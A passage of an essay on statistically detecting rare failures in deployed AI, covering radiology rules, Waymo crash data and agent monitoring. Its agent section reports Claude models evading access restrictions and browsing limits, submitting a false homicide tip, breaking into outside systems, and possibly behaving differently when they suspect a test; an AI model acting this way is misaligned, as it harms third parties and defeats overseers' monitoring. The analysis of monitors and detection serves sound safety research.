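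Professional standards go further. In 2026, ACR and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine approved a practice parameter under which imaging facilities should test each tool locally before use, monitor it for drift, and define rules for when to stop using it. On 1 December 2026 ACR announced an accreditation programme based on the parameter, as Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026) reports. Ten pilot sites will start in early 2027. The programme will also cover some AI that the FDA does not regulate as a device.

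### No method and no sample size

Neither the AI Act nor the FDA's reporting rules specify a statistical method, a minimum number of cases or an exception for small sites. The AI Act simplifies some paperwork for small companies that make AI, but not for those that use it. Coombs and colleagues describe the ARCH-AI criteria as "intentionally not prescriptive", so that sites can adapt them.

This flexibility lets a small site comply without learning much. The clinic with 1,000 veterans could plot its precision every year, comply with any of these documents, and still have only a one-in-five chance of noticing the drop that was obvious in the VA's national data. If the rules instead set a minimum sample size large enough to detect that drop 80% of the time, a clinic with fewer than about 10,000 patients could not meet it from a two-year comparison.

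Kolla and colleagues propose that regulators set thresholds for acceptable drift and audit models regularly. At a small site, most breaches of a threshold on the observed result would be due to chance. If the limit were a four-point drop in precision from one year to the next, about a quarter of clinics with 100 high-risk patients would breach it even if nothing had changed.

It would make more sense to ask each site for the smallest failure its own checks could detect, and to make someone with more data responsible for detecting smaller ones. The maker is the obvious candidate, because it can collect results from every customer and under the AI Act it is already expected to use data from deployers. But the maker has a commercial interest in the results, which is a reason to prefer an independent registry. Small sites would have to send their data in either case, and a hospital without an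 analyst may struggle to do even that.

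## Driverless cars: rare deaths and new cities

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has data that most makers of medical AI lack. It runs every copy of its system, and US rules require it to report even minor crashes. It also voluntarily publishes its mileage. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* notes that other companies do not publish theirs, so outsiders cannot work out how often their cars crash. But deaths are so rare that even Waymo does not yet have enough data to show whether its cars cause fewer than human drivers do.

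### 275 million miles without a death

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013, a rate of $p = 1.09 \times 10^{-8}$ per mile. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the cars' rate is no higher takes $n \approx 3/p$, or about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. The human death rate also changes over time, and *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles for 2022, which would lower the requirement to 224 million miles.

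If $k$ deaths occur, the cars must drive far enough that human drivers would have caused $k$ or fewer only 5% of the time:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to 578 million. But a company cannot simply drive on to the next threshold after each death, because a car exactly as deadly as a human driver would then pass at one of the first three thresholds about 9% of the time instead of 5%.

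It takes more miles to show that the cars are safer if the improvement is small. Kalra and Paddock calculated that cars with a death rate 20% below the human rate would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of proving the difference. If the rate were 80% lower, 578 million miles would probably be enough, because the cars would have two deaths or fewer over that distance 87% of the time.

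### What Waymo's miles can show

By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages it publishes.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
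| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

All three outcomes now have enough events for a conclusion. Even for serious crashes, the 95% interval for the reduction is roughly 85% to 99%. Waymo leaves a crash out of the serious-crash row until it obtains the police report, but three more serious crashes would still leave a reduction of about 90%. An earlier, peer-reviewed version of the comparison covered 56.7 million miles. In that paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) found no type of crash in which Waymo was significantly worse.

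Some types of crash are still too rare to judge. Waymo had nine head-on crashes that set off an airbag, compared with the 13 that human drivers would have had, but the difference could be due to chance. The company draws no conclusion about deaths because it says it has not driven enough miles, and it does not report deaths separately.

Waymo's mileage is close to RAND's 275 million, but this means little because RAND's benchmark is a national average that includes freeways and rural roads, while Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets in a few cities. Outside analysts raise a similar concern, that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

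### A new city, a new release

In September 2025, Waymo (2025) made no comparison for Atlanta because it had driven too few miles there. Waymo first included Atlanta in the analysis in its June 2026 update. The next table gives the later figures by city.

| City | Million miles | Serious crashes: expected, actual | Injury crashes: expected, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 9.5, 1 | 180, 52 |
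| San Francisco | 82.4 | 33, 2 | 553, 55 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10, 0 | 167, 58 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6, 0 | 68, 11 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9, 0 | 56, 7 |

Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta. But cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 15% chance of having no serious crashes there, and the true rate could be as much as 1.6 times the human rate. The injury count, by contrast, is already conclusive.

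An insurer has to price liability cover for driverless cars in a new city before they have a crash record there. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) applied partial pooling to 648 Waymo crashes of any severity in four cities. The simplest version gave a city's own crash rate a weight of 0.46 in Phoenix but only 0.12 in Austin. For Miami, which had no usable record, a fuller model gave a 95% interval of 0.05 to 11 crashes per million miles.

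Even that may be too optimistic. The central estimates for Miami, Boston and Denver were between 0.7 and 1.2, while the lowest rate in the four existing cities was 2.9. The calculation seems to have left out the effect of the main software version, which multiplies the crash rate by about six in the fitted model.

New software raises the same problem in every city at once. Waymo combines the miles from all its releases because splitting them would leave too few for each comparison. This is reasonable for measuring the service's overall effect, but it means most of the miles come from software the cars no longer run.

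The table shows how soon a CUSUM could detect a Waymo release that doubled a crash rate. If the old rate is $\lambda$ per million miles, each million miles adds $\lambda(2\ln 2 - 1)$, or about $0.39\lambda$, to the evidence. The table uses the alarm threshold from the blood-culture example ($\log 1000$) and the pace of 4 million miles a week from an earlier Waymo update. It assumes the whole fleet switches at once.

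| Outcome | Million miles to detect a doubling | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 1,600 | 8 years |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 61 | 15 weeks |
| Any reported injury | 27 | 7 weeks |

Waymo would replace the software long before serious crashes revealed the problem. Injury crashes would reveal it after 27 million miles. The whole fleet drives that far within two months, but it is three times the distance the cars had driven in Atlanta.

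### Minor crashes as stand-ins

Counting frequent minor events in place of rare serious ones is an old idea in this field. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, judged that 6.1 million miles with a trained operator on board were enough to detect moderate to large differences in the rate of the mildest collisions. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, showing that driverless cars match the human rate of reported injuries takes 3.9 million miles without an injury, while showing the same for deaths takes 275 million miles without a death.

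A count of minor crashes can be used to estimate deaths only if the ratio between the two is stable. Waymo's figures allow a similar test using serious crashes in place of deaths. Among human drivers, the expected number of serious crashes is 5% to 6% of the number of injury crashes in four of the five cities, and 3.4% in Atlanta. The ratio is therefore fairly stable for human drivers.

The human ratio of serious crashes to injury crashes does not seem to carry over to driverless cars. At that ratio, Waymo's 183 injury crashes should have come with about ten serious ones, but there were three. If the ratio held, three or fewer would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. Using injury crashes to estimate serious ones would have made the cars look more dangerous than they are.

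The likely reason is that the cars have a different mix of crashes. Waymo had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had 404. It had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, about half the 169 that human drivers would have had, and these make up nearly half of its total. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out that any type of crash becomes a smaller share of the total if its rate falls by more than the overall rate.

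The error could also go the other way. Suppose an update prevents many low-speed crashes but makes the car slower to recognise pedestrians at night. Injury crashes might fall while deaths rise. Counting each type of crash separately would help, but each count would be smaller.

Milder events are even less reliable. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions (not counting those with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists), both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mile an hour. Austin has the highest rate of the four cities in Jang's data, which count every reported crash, but the lowest in Waymo's injury data. Jang's estimate of the miles driven in each city probably explains part of the discrepancy, because it relied on cumulative shares and so understates the miles in a city where Waymo has grown recently.

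A stand-in for deaths, such as injuries, is still useful as a warning, since a rise in injuries is bad whatever happens to deaths. It is much less useful for showing that deaths have not risen.

### Prior evidence and the worst case

The other way to deal with the shortage of data is to add evidence from before the cars reached the road, such as simulations and checks of the backup systems. Bayesian inference can combine this evidence with road miles, but it normally needs a complete prior distribution for the death rate. With no deaths on record, the result depends heavily on the shape of that distribution, which nobody can justify in detail.

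Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. In the main example of Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the assessor states only a confidence $\theta$ that the death rate is at most $\epsilon$, one-hundredth of the human rate $p$, and a floor below which no car's rate can lie. The method then searches all the distributions that fit this statement for the one least favourable to the car. If there have been no deaths, that distribution puts probability $\theta$ exactly at $\epsilon$ and the rest just above $p$. After $n$ miles, the confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers is

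$$\frac{\theta e^{-\epsilon n}}{\theta e^{-\epsilon n} + (1-\theta)e^{-pn}}$$

and setting this to 95% gives

$$n = \frac{\ln\big(19(1-\theta)/\theta\big)}{p - \epsilon}$$

An assessor who starts out 95% confident needs no test miles, and one who starts out 90% confident needs 69 million miles without a death. The requirement rises to 273 million miles at 50% confidence, almost the same as RAND's figure, and to 476 million at 10%.

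The method is therefore only as good as the argument for the 90%. The target also looks too ambitious. If Waymo's cars had one-hundredth of the human rate of serious crashes, there would have been only a 2% chance of three or more such crashes. Deaths might differ, though, and the count includes crashes that other drivers caused. This is easy to fix, because a target of one-tenth of the human rate raises the requirement only to 76 million miles.

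The confidence is harder to defend. Waymo cites a simulation of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. To turn such results into a probability, we need to know how often good simulated results are matched on the road. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that tests of this kind still lack a proper statistical basis.

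A single death removes the advantage. By the same theorem, an assessor with 90% prior confidence would then need about 1.6 billion miles, while RAND's method needs 435 million. The requirement now depends on the floor, which Zhao and colleagues set at one death per $10^{15}$ miles. The worst case moves the good car down to that floor, where a death is almost impossible, so the death counts as strong evidence that the car is a bad one. With a floor of one per $10^{12}$ miles, the requirement would be about 0.9 billion. An assessor could easily overlook the choice of floor, because it makes no difference until someone dies.

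### Taking the evidence to another city

Zhao and colleagues also consider a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death in one city and then moves to a second. The same calculation applies to a new software version. The miles that the car must drive in the second city, again without a death, depend on how sure the assessor is that it is no more dangerous there:

| Confidence that the new city is no worse | Further miles needed |
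|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

At 80%, the car needs more miles in the second city than it did in the first, because the assessor began with a strong belief about the first city but knows only that the second is probably no worse. More driving in the first city helps only up to a point. An extremely long record without a death suggests the first city is exceptionally safe, which makes it harder to assume the second matches it.

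*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) also finds that old evidence loses much of its value. In its example, a car moves from winter to summer driving in one city, with 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. By its calculation, 1,000 traffic scenarios without a failure in winter replace only about 120 in summer.

These methods treat all miles within a city or season alike. In *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, Popov (2025) shows that this can make the result too optimistic, even for a method designed to be conservative. Suppose that 5% of 275 million miles without a death were on wet roads at night. Those 14 million miles alone are consistent with a death rate of up to 22 per 100 million miles, 20 times the human average, and a rainier city would have more wet miles at night.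 In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) found that records which do not distinguish false alarms from missed hazards can also lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously.

Salako and Muhammad also describe a proposal by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini that requires less certainty at the start. The company deploys in stages, and at each stage the assessor calculates a conservative probability that the system will get through a limited further period without a failure. In a new city, the company would start with a few cars and add more as the driving record grows. Nobody could measure the risk of the first million miles in advance, but fewer people would be exposed to it.

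## General-purpose AI agents: rare actions found late

A general-purpose AI agent is a language model that can use tools such as a web browser. It does so many kinds of work that its developer cannot list all the possible failures in advance, whereas a robotaxi company can define a crash before one happens. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes some failures that the company had not planned for. During tests and internal use, its Claude models ran commands on a server through a software flaw, got around a token or a fee that restricted access to data, used link-shortening services to evade limits on a browsing tool, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website.

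One such form was on a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it reached the police page and filled in the form, indicating that it might have information. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

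Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to PhillyVoice's *Anthropic AI model submitted false tip about a homicide case* (2026). It took Anthropic 72 days to detect the action and another nine to report it. (PhillyVoice dates the tip to 28 July, which would make the first delay 62 days.) The police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic says the cases in its report had minimal real-world impact. That seems right for this tip, but because a spam filter caught it before anyone read it.

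### What an error-rate monitor would have recorded

*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that most of the cases were found in a review of transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did. The review began in July with cybersecurity tests and later widened to other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The operator of one link-shortening service also contacted Anthropic. None of the accounts mentions a statistical alarm.

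A monitor that counted failed tasks would probably have recorded most of these actions as successes. Haiku did what it was asked to do on a web page, and an agent that gets around a fee and returns the right data has also completed its task. Anthropic calls most of the behaviours "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given, and a score for completed tasks rewards such workarounds.

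Even if a monitor had counted the false tip as an error, the measured error rate would barely have changed. Suppose an agent runs 10,000 tasks a week and fails at 10% of them. One more error raises the weekly error rate by 0.01 percentage points, while chance alone typically moves it by 0.3 points.

Counting harmful actions separately is better because a single one is then easy to notice. Suppose a developer tolerates one such action per million runs and considers ten per million unacceptable. A CUSUM with the alarm threshold from the blood-culture example ($\log 1000$) would need about 490,000 labelled runs to detect the higher rate. The agent would take the harmful action about five times in those runs, and whether that is acceptable depends on the action.

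### Low stakes and high stakes

In *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguished between low-stakes and high-stakes settings. A setting is low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, and only the system's average behaviour matters, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. If the system starts making mistakes in new situations, its developers see the results and retrain it. In a high-stakes setting, a few bad decisions can do serious damage before anyone can correct the system. Christiano was concerned with extreme cases, such as AI systems that seize resources or corrupt their own training process, but the distinction is also useful for less extreme ones.

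Suppose an agent sends a false tip once in 100,000 runs, completes a million runs a week, and nobody notices for ten weeks. It will have sent 100 false tips. If a clerk needs five minutes to discard each one, they take about a day's work in total, and the developer can fix the problem afterwards. But if one tip in a hundred led to the arrest of an innocent person, the same model, with the same error rate and delay, would probably have caused an arrest before anyone noticed.

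Control charts, conformal tests and the other sequential methods are therefore best suited to low-stakes settings. They limit how long a raised error rate can go unnoticed, but they can detect it only after errors have occurred. Stakes are a matter of degree, since a missed infection is serious for the patient even if a hospital can tolerate a few while it evaluates a model.

In a high-stakes setting, the evidence has to come before the first failure, and simple testing then becomes very expensive. Suppose a developer wants at most a 5% chance of any failure in the next $N$ runs. The probability of failure per run must be below about $0.05/N$. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes

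$$n \approx \frac{3}{0.05/N} = 60N$$

test runs without a failure. An agent that will do 1,000 tasks would need 60,000 successful tests first. The mileage calculation for driverless cars follows the same logic, but there every test mile at least resembles the miles to come.

### One run in five, or one in 120 million

Statistical monitoring needs repeated cases that are similar enough to share one error rate. A fixed test can provide them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs (21%, exact 95% confidence interval 10% to 36%), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people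 and organisations.

The figure is completely different for another set of incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The company searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe, so the rate is about one in 120 million. But most of those transcripts were not cybersecurity tests with a faulty connection to the internet. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and among these the rate is one in 2.3 million.

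None of these rates would help a business that uses Claude to fill in forms. The 21% comes from a hacking exercise without safeguards, and the denominator of 481 million is mostly runs in which such an incident could hardly have happened. Mileage is a reasonable measure of a car's exposure, even though the risk varies from city to city. For an agent, the analyst has to decide what counts as an opportunity for a given failure, and that choice can change the rate by a factor of millions.

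The October report does not allow even this much. Its incidents show that these actions happen, but readers cannot tell how often because, as Rijo points out, the report omits the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed and the share of runs affected.

### Labels that someone has to look for

An agent's harmful action gets labelled only when somebody recognises it in a transcript or the affected person complains, whereas the blood-culture result arrived whether or not anyone suspected the model, and a crash is hard to miss. The Philadelphia police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them, so they did not complain.

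Searches can also miss incidents. Anthropic's first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests and identified three of the four break-ins. It missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. The company noticed that set in August, while assembling transcripts to share with the evaluation organisation METR, and found the fourth break-in there, about seven months after it happened in January.

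The scan of 481 million transcripts found all four known incidents again, but this is weak evidence of its sensitivity. With only four cases, the exact 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from 40% to 100%. The four are also not a random sample of all incidents. Earlier searches had already found them, so they may be easier to detect than the rest.

Reading a random sample of the transcripts that the first stage did not flag would not reliably show how many incidents it missed. Suppose a person reads 300 of these roughly 472 million transcripts and finds nothing. By the rule of three, up to 1% of them, or about 4.7 million, could still contain an incident. Inserting many kinds of artificial incidents and counting how many the search detects would be more informative, although real incidents may not resemble any that the test's designers thought of. The second stage used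 Claude itself to review the flagged transcripts, so its verdicts are proxy labels from a judging model. If that model fails to recognise a type of action as harmful, it will mislabel that action every time.

### Replacing the model, and testing it

A record of past behaviour is useful only while the model stays much the same. The January break-in involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. By the time Anthropic found the break-in, the UK institute was already publishing results for Mythos 5. Waymo's software releases cause the same problem, but its cars keep doing the same job. A developer may change an agent's model, tools, instructions and tasks within a few months.

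Responding to an incident also changes the system, which makes the earlier failure rate out of date. Fortune reports that Anthropic is modifying its training to make such behaviour less likely, and the company has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring tools work reliably. Anthropic says the new tools blocked every case in its report, but the company already knew about these cases, so they are a weaker test than incidents it has yet to discover.

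Tests before release could replace some of the missing evidence, provided that the model behaves the same way in tests and in use. Anthropic said in November 2026 that its newer model Claude Mythos 5.2 voices suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models do, and that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. (Help Net Security reported this in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.)

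A simple calculation shows how large the resulting error could be. Let $s$ be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test, $r_1$ its rate of harmful actions in those runs, and $r_0$ its rate in the others. The test then measures

$$r_{\text{test}} = s\,r_1 + (1-s)\,r_0$$

Suppose a model suspects a test in 90% of test runs and never in real use, and takes a harmful action in 1% of the runs where it does not suspect a test. The harmful action will then occur in 0.1% of test runs, a tenth of the rate in real use. Running more tests will narrow the confidence interval around 0.1% without bringing the estimate closer to 1%.

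The error could also go the other way, because a model that thinks its actions have no consequences may behave worse than it would in real use. In the four break-ins, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. Both the size and the direction of the difference between tests and real use are therefore uncertain. Evaluators can compare runs in which the model says it suspects a test with runs in which it doesn't, but a model may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

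### Forecasting behaviour too rare to see

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to learn more from a small test. An ordinary test sends each query once and counts the failures. The proposed method instead estimates each query's elicitation probability, the probability that the model responds to it with a particular unwanted behaviour. This distinguishes a query that fails once in a million attempts from a perfectly safe one, though the two look the same in an ordinary test.

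The forecast uses extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. The largest value in a sample tends to grow in a regular way as the sample gets bigger. For each query with elicitation probability $p$, the analyst calculates the score

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

which increases with $p$ and spreads out the tiny probabilities. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries that score above $\psi$ falls roughly in a straight line:

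$$\log P(\text{score} > \psi) \approx a\psi + b, \qquad a < 0$$

The analyst fits this line to the riskiest queries in the test. In a sample of $n$ queries, the highest score is typically the one that a share $1/n$ of all queries exceed. Setting the left-hand side to $-\log n$ gives

$$\psi_n \approx \frac{\log n + b}{|a|}$$

and converting $\psi_n$ back into a probability gives the forecast for the riskiest of $n$ queries.

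The formula implies a simple pattern. If we write the highest probability as $10^{-k}$, then $k$ shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a probability of $10^{-9}$ and the riskiest of 1,000 has $10^{-6}$. The factor is 2/3, and the forecast continues as follows:

| Queries | $k$ | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query |
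|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | one in a billion |
| 1,000 | 6 | one in a million |
| 10,000 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 2.7 | 0.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.8 | 1.7% |

If the same line holds throughout, a developer who sent each query once would see the behaviour about once in 7.5 million queries. An ordinary test with 1,000 queries would almost certainly find no occurrences. By the rule of three, that result would rule out only rates above 0.3%, or about 22,000 occurrences in 7.5 million queries.

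Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry and taking power-seeking actions. They forecast risks for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested, and 86% of their forecasts of the riskiest query's probability were within a factor of ten of the actual value. This accuracy is useful for deciding whether a behaviour is likely to appear once in a thousand uses or once in a billion, but a factor of ten in either direction is a wide margin for a safety limit.

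Like estimates based on a model's confidence, this forecast gets its extra precision from an assumption, in this case that the line stays straight. Small errors in fitting the line also become larger errors in the forecast. If the riskiest of 1,000 queries in the example had a probability of $10^{-6.5}$ instead of $10^{-6}$, the forecast for a million queries would be 0.36% instead of 1.7%.

The test queries must also come from the same source as those the model receives after deployment. A forecast based on typical consumer questions would be of little use for a small hospital's requests, and a new kind of task would have its own trend line.

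For a specific short answer, the developer can calculate a very small elicitation probability from the probabilities the model gives to each word. This is harder for an agent, which may browse dozens of pages before it does something harmful and may get there in thousands of ways. Estimating the probability then requires running the whole task many times, and a probability of one in a million would take millions of runs. Even with extrapolation, someone has to name a behaviour before anyone can forecast it, as the false tip illustrates. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its instructions banned logins, purchases and destructive submissions but "did not rule out form submissions".

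### A diagnostic agent that passes cases to clinicians

A hospital that cannot measure every failure can restrict an agent to the cases where the evidence is good. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that does this. The agent is a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, that runs on the hospital's own computers. It takes a patient's history, requests examination findings, laboratory tests and scans, and proposes a diagnosis. The system then accepts the diagnosis automatically or sends it to a clinician.

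To decide, the software hides the agent's reasoning and diagnosis, then asks the same model to rate whether the remaining evidence is enough for a diagnosis, on a five-level scale from "not sufficient at all" to "fully sufficient". It reads the probability the model gives to each level, corrects for the model's bias towards certain levels when the record is blank, and averages the result into a score between 0 and 1. Hiding the reasoning is meant to stop a persuasive explanation from inflating the score.

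Before deployment, the hospital sets a score threshold on its own labelled cases, aiming to accept the half with the highest scores. It then checks that the accepted diagnoses are accurate enough, which requires the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval (the Wilson interval) for their accuracy to be at least 95%. If the agent fails this check, the hospital can have it repeat each consultation five times and use the consensus. If that also fails, clinicians review everything.

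| Group of cases | Cases | Accuracy of a single run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven acute conditions (MIRA-v2) | 551 | 84% | Single run accepted |
| Acute abdominal pain (CDM) | 599 | 81% | Five runs needed |
| Many specialties (VivaBench) | 274 | 48% | Clinicians review all |
| Liver cancer, with extra difficult cases | 514 | 80% | Clinicians review all |

In the first group, 98.9% of the automatically accepted diagnoses were right, and the system sent 85 of the 88 wrong diagnoses to clinicians. In the second group, the figure for single runs was 96.7%, which is above the target but not by enough to pass the check. Even if all 300 accepted cases had counted towards the check, the lower limit would have been 94.5%.

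These results are a good reason not to copy a threshold from another hospital. The first two groups come from the same hospital database, MIMIC-IV, and still had to be handled differently. Accuracy for the abdominal cases was only three points lower, so a hospital could not have predicted the outcome from overall accuracy. Qiu and colleagues conclude that no single measure of reliability works across such different groups, so their method sets each threshold locally. However, the table does not isolate differences between hospitals, because the groups differ in format as well as in patients. The liver cases, for example, were finished records rather than consultations.

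Setting a threshold locally requires local labels. If all $n$ accepted diagnoses are right, the lower limit is

$$\frac{n}{n + 1.645^2}$$

and it reaches 95% at 52 accepted cases, or 104 cases in all if the agent accepts half. A single error raises the requirement to 87 accepted cases. With 20 labelled cases, of which the agent accepts ten, the limit is 79% at best. An agent that is right 98% of the time would also get all 52 right only 35% of the time, so a small hospital would often have to reject a good agent or collect more cases. The Wilson interval is slightly lenient here. An agent that is right exactly 95% of the time would pass with 52 correct cases 7% of the time, not 5%.

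Repeating the consultation helps with only some errors. Five runs can reveal that the agent is wavering between two similar conditions. But if a scan is missing from the record, the agent may reach the same wrong diagnosis every time, and the agreement looks like evidence that the diagnosis is right.

The same small model also judged whether each diagnosis matched the reference. It agreed with a larger model in 99.5% of MIRA-v2 cases, but in only 86% to 90% of VivaBench cases. A judge that is wrong in one case in ten could not verify a 95% target.

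After deployment, nobody reviews the cases the agent accepts, so they get no label, just as the cancelled blood cultures in Amsterdam got none. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 consultations a year, the agent accepts 500, and a clinician checks a random tenth of those. If the share of wrong diagnoses rises from 1% to 5%, a CUSUM with a threshold of $\log 1000$ needs about 167 labels to detect the change, which would take more than three years to collect. Checking every accepted case would cut this to four months but would remove the reason for having the agent.

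### Many users of one model

Unlike a hospital's own prediction model, a general-purpose agent may have millions of users, so its developer can collect far more evidence than any one user can. Detecting a tenfold rise in harmful actions from one per million requires 490,000 runs. A site with 1,000 runs a year would take about 490 years to accumulate that many, while a developer with a million runs a week would take half a week. The developer can also search all its past transcripts for an action that one user reports, and a correction to the model can protect every site at once.

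But customers also share the failures, because a new release that takes a harmful action ten times per million runs may do so for every customer from the first day. With a million runs a week and immediate labels, the developer could raise an alarm after about five incidents. If it takes ten weeks to recognise the action, as in Philadelphia, about 100 incidents will have occurred by then. Agreement between sites is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a thousand hospitals that use the same model may all receive the same wrong answer.

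Pooling is also limited to evidence that reaches the developer. Hospitals often run an agent on their own computers to keep patient records there, so the developer never sees the transcripts. Sites could share counts of checked and wrong diagnoses without sharing the records, but they would have to define cases and errors the same way.

Some tasks are rare even in a very large collection of transcripts. Suppose a task makes up one in ten million runs and the agent does serious harm in 1% of them. A collection of 481 million transcripts would contain about 48 examples of the task, and the chance that none of them shows the harm would be 62%. A developer who found all 48 and saw no failure could only conclude that the rate of harm on that task is probably below about 6%.
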